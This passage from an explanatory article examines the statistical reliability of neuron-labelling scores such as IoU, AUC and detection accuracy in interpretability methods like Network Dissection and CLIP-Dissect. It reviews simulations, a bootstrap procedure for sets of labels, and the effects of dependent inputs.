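| IoU | 1,000–1,500 or 500–510 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.10 |

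IoU's large apparent advantage over AUC on the rare concept is misleading. A concept in ten inputs can't have an IoU above 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02 with this neuron, so an error of 0.10 is five times the highest possible score.

Accuracy has the smallest error in both columns, but that helps only if the error is small compared with the differences between labels, and for rare concepts those differences can be tiny. If a neuron is active exactly on the 0.1% of inputs that contain its concept, the right label has an accuracy of 1 and a label that fits nothing has 0.999. Under the bound, it would take about 21 million inputs to guarantee that the right label scores higher. Far fewer would be enough in practice, because both labels are scored on the same inputs and share most of their errors.

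All these errors are worst cases. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that Hoeffding's inequality ignores how variable the data are. For one concept with ten pictures and a real detection accuracy of 0.90, the bound is 0.43, but the actual error stays within 0.20 more than 95% of the time. In their own tests on 24 medical imaging tasks, reliable error ranges needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases.

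Researchers can avoid correcting for the number of concepts by choosing a label on half of the data and scoring it on the other half. Luck in the search then can't inflate the score, and with 5,000 test inputs the accuracy error is 0.019. However, this score can't show whether another label would have been better.

### What the simulations found

Yan and colleagues simulated neurons and concepts with known true scores. In their first experiment, the neuron was active on 5% of inputs. For each dataset size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed within.

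For one concept, which appeared in 5% of inputs and overlapped with the neuron on 3%, accuracy converged fastest, followed by AUC, then IoU, activation coverage and detection accuracy at similar rates. Under the bound, AUC should have converged slightly slower than detection accuracy. It probably converged faster because half of a yes-or-no AUC depends on inputs without the concept, which are plentiful in the dataset.

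The other concept appeared in only 0.1% of inputs, and the neuron fired on 90% of those inputs. Accuracy again had the smallest error, and AUC and detection accuracy did much worse than IoU and activation coverage. Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another score when a concept is too rare for AUC.

That advice doesn't follow from these results, because the real scores differ so much in size. Activation coverage is only 0.018 here, and with 10,000 inputs its error is about 0.012, or 65% of its value. Detection accuracy has a larger error, about 0.20, but that is only 22% of its value of 0.90.

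The second experiment simulated a full search. Each trial had 1,000 concepts with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%, and random amounts of overlap with the neuron. Yan and colleagues measured how far the chosen concept's real score fell short of the best one. For every score, the shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n*, as the theory predicts. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as much data.

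Accuracy again had the smallest shortfall and AUC the second smallest. But every concept in this experiment has an accuracy between 0.85 and 1, while IoU can range from 0 to 1. Even a badly chosen label has an accuracy close to the best label's, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing labels by accuracy identifies the right concept more often.

They have no formula for correlation, AUPRC, the mean activation difference or pointwise mutual information. In simulations where the concept appeared in 0.2% of inputs, the errors of these scores also shrank at about the same rate. So did the errors of most scores for the output neurons of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images. The error of AUC shrank faster, perhaps because these neurons separate their classes almost perfectly.

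Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on hidden neurons with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One neuron's labels over the four runs included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". They judge that the labels became more accurate with more images, but they show only a few examples.

### A set of labels instead of one

To find out how much a label depends on the particular sample, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by resampling an existing one. Their procedure, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labelling method:

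1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset until the new dataset is as large as the original. An image can be drawn more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the label.
3. Repeat this *K* times (100 in their experiments) and count how often each label wins.
4. Put the most frequent label in a set, then the next most frequent, and so on until the set accounts for at least 95% of the runs.

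If "dog" won 70 runs, "puppy" 20, "wolf" six and other labels four, the set would be "dog", "puppy" and "wolf".

Statisticians call the probability that such a set contains the right label its *coverage*, which is unrelated to activation coverage. A coverage of 95% means that if researchers repeated the procedure on many new datasets, 95% of the sets would contain the right label.

The "right" label here is the one with the highest score on the whole distribution. If the score is activation coverage, that label may be "outdoors", and more data would only make the procedure choose it more reliably. Default labels for weak activations could be very stable for the same reason.

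Yan and colleagues assume that the right label is in the list and that its real score is higher than every other label's by at least Δ. If every measured score is within Δ ÷ 2 of its real value, no other label can score higher than the right one. They use the error bound to calculate *p*, an upper limit on the probability that a single run picks the wrong label.

The set leaves out at most five of the 100 runs, so any label that wins six or more must be in it. The theorem is more conservative because it counts only the cases where at most four runs go wrong. If the runs are independent, it gives a coverage of at least 99.7% when *p* is 0.01 and at least 44% when *p* is 0.05. The published proof swaps *p* and 1 − *p*, so it doesn't support the formula, but the formula follows from the simple counting argument.

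The assumption that runs are independent is a bigger problem. The value of *p* applies to fresh datasets, but all 100 runs resample the same pictures. Suppose a neuron fires on 75% of all poodles but happens to fire on all ten in the dataset, which has a 5.6% chance. Every resample that contains poodles will then give "poodle" a detection accuracy of 1.00. André and colleagues warn that error ranges which shrink to a single point like this hide the uncertainty about unseen data. If the formula held for resamples, running 10,000 of them could bring the coverage close to 100% without any new pictures.

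The required margin is also large. Broden has 63,305 images, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Even if every image counted towards the IoU, reaching *p* = 0.01 would require a margin of about 0.02. In La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison, two competing labels for one unit differed by only 0.0004.

Near-ties like this are a known difficulty for the bootstrap. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, build the set differently. For each candidate, they use half of the data to find its strongest rival and the other half to test whether that rival is better. The set keeps every candidate whose rival the test doesn't show to be better. For large samples, each of the tied best candidates has the intended probability of being in the set, however many candidates there are. The method compares averages over inputs, so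 it would work directly for accuracy, but it would have to be adapted for IoU, which is a ratio.

### Results on real networks

Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. The table gives the average share of runs won by the most frequent label and the average number of labels needed to account for 90% of the runs:

| Network | Top label, Network Dissection | Top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect |
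|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

They suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the position of the activations. That can't be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection was by far the less stable method on ConvNeXt.

A label can have a low share of the runs even when the neuron's meaning is clear. If some runs produce "signage" and others "slogan", the label looks unstable, although both words describe much the same pictures. A wrong label can also have a high share, because a biased score can favor it in every run.

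Resampling takes little extra computation because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect with Broden's concepts, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time, but with a list of 20,000 words, they took longer than computing the activations.

### When the inputs aren't independent

The bounds assume independent inputs, but pixels in the same photograph are far from independent. If 50 photographs each contain a dog that fills 4,000 pixels, the dataset has 200,000 dog pixels but only 50 dogs. With 1,000 concepts, the error bound for detection accuracy is 0.005 if each pixel counts as an independent input and 0.33 if each photograph does.

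*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses correlated results in language-model tests where several questions refer to one passage. If the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as a single observation, and if they are uncorrelated, every question counts separately. The effective number of observations is usually somewhere in between. Pixel scores have the same problem, so it is safest to resample whole images, and to keep photographs of the same place or frames from the same video together.

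Yan and colleagues call independent sampling a mild assumption and say that Network Dissection meets it. That is doubtful for a curated mixture like Broden, where how often a texture appears depends on the size of the texture collection its makers included. The bound therefore applies to an imaginary population with the same mixture of pictures.

Dropping more of the rare concepts reduces the sampling error. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of concept directions in a ResNet-50, used only the 148 of Broden's 584 objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area. The worst error bound for detection accuracy falls from 0.73 with all of Broden's concepts to 0.17 with these 148. But a neuron for one of the dropped objects can no longer get its correct label.

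Collecting more pictures of the rare concepts avoids this loss. With 1,000 concepts, keeping the detection accuracy error to 0.05 requires about 2,100 pictures of each concept, while Broden has an average of 491 per object. But adding pictures of selected concepts changes their frequency, which also changes their IoU and activation coverage.

Resampling can't reveal anything missing from the original pictures, so a label could score highest in all 100 runs on ADE20K and still score lower than a different label on Pascal.

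Averages over many features can hide this kind of instability too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined the scores that language models give to descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The mean score hid large changes in the ranking of individual features. The top features on one text collection, or even one draw of examples, overlapped with the top features on another only slightly more than expected by chance. Anyone who selects a few features for their high scores should therefore score them again on new text.
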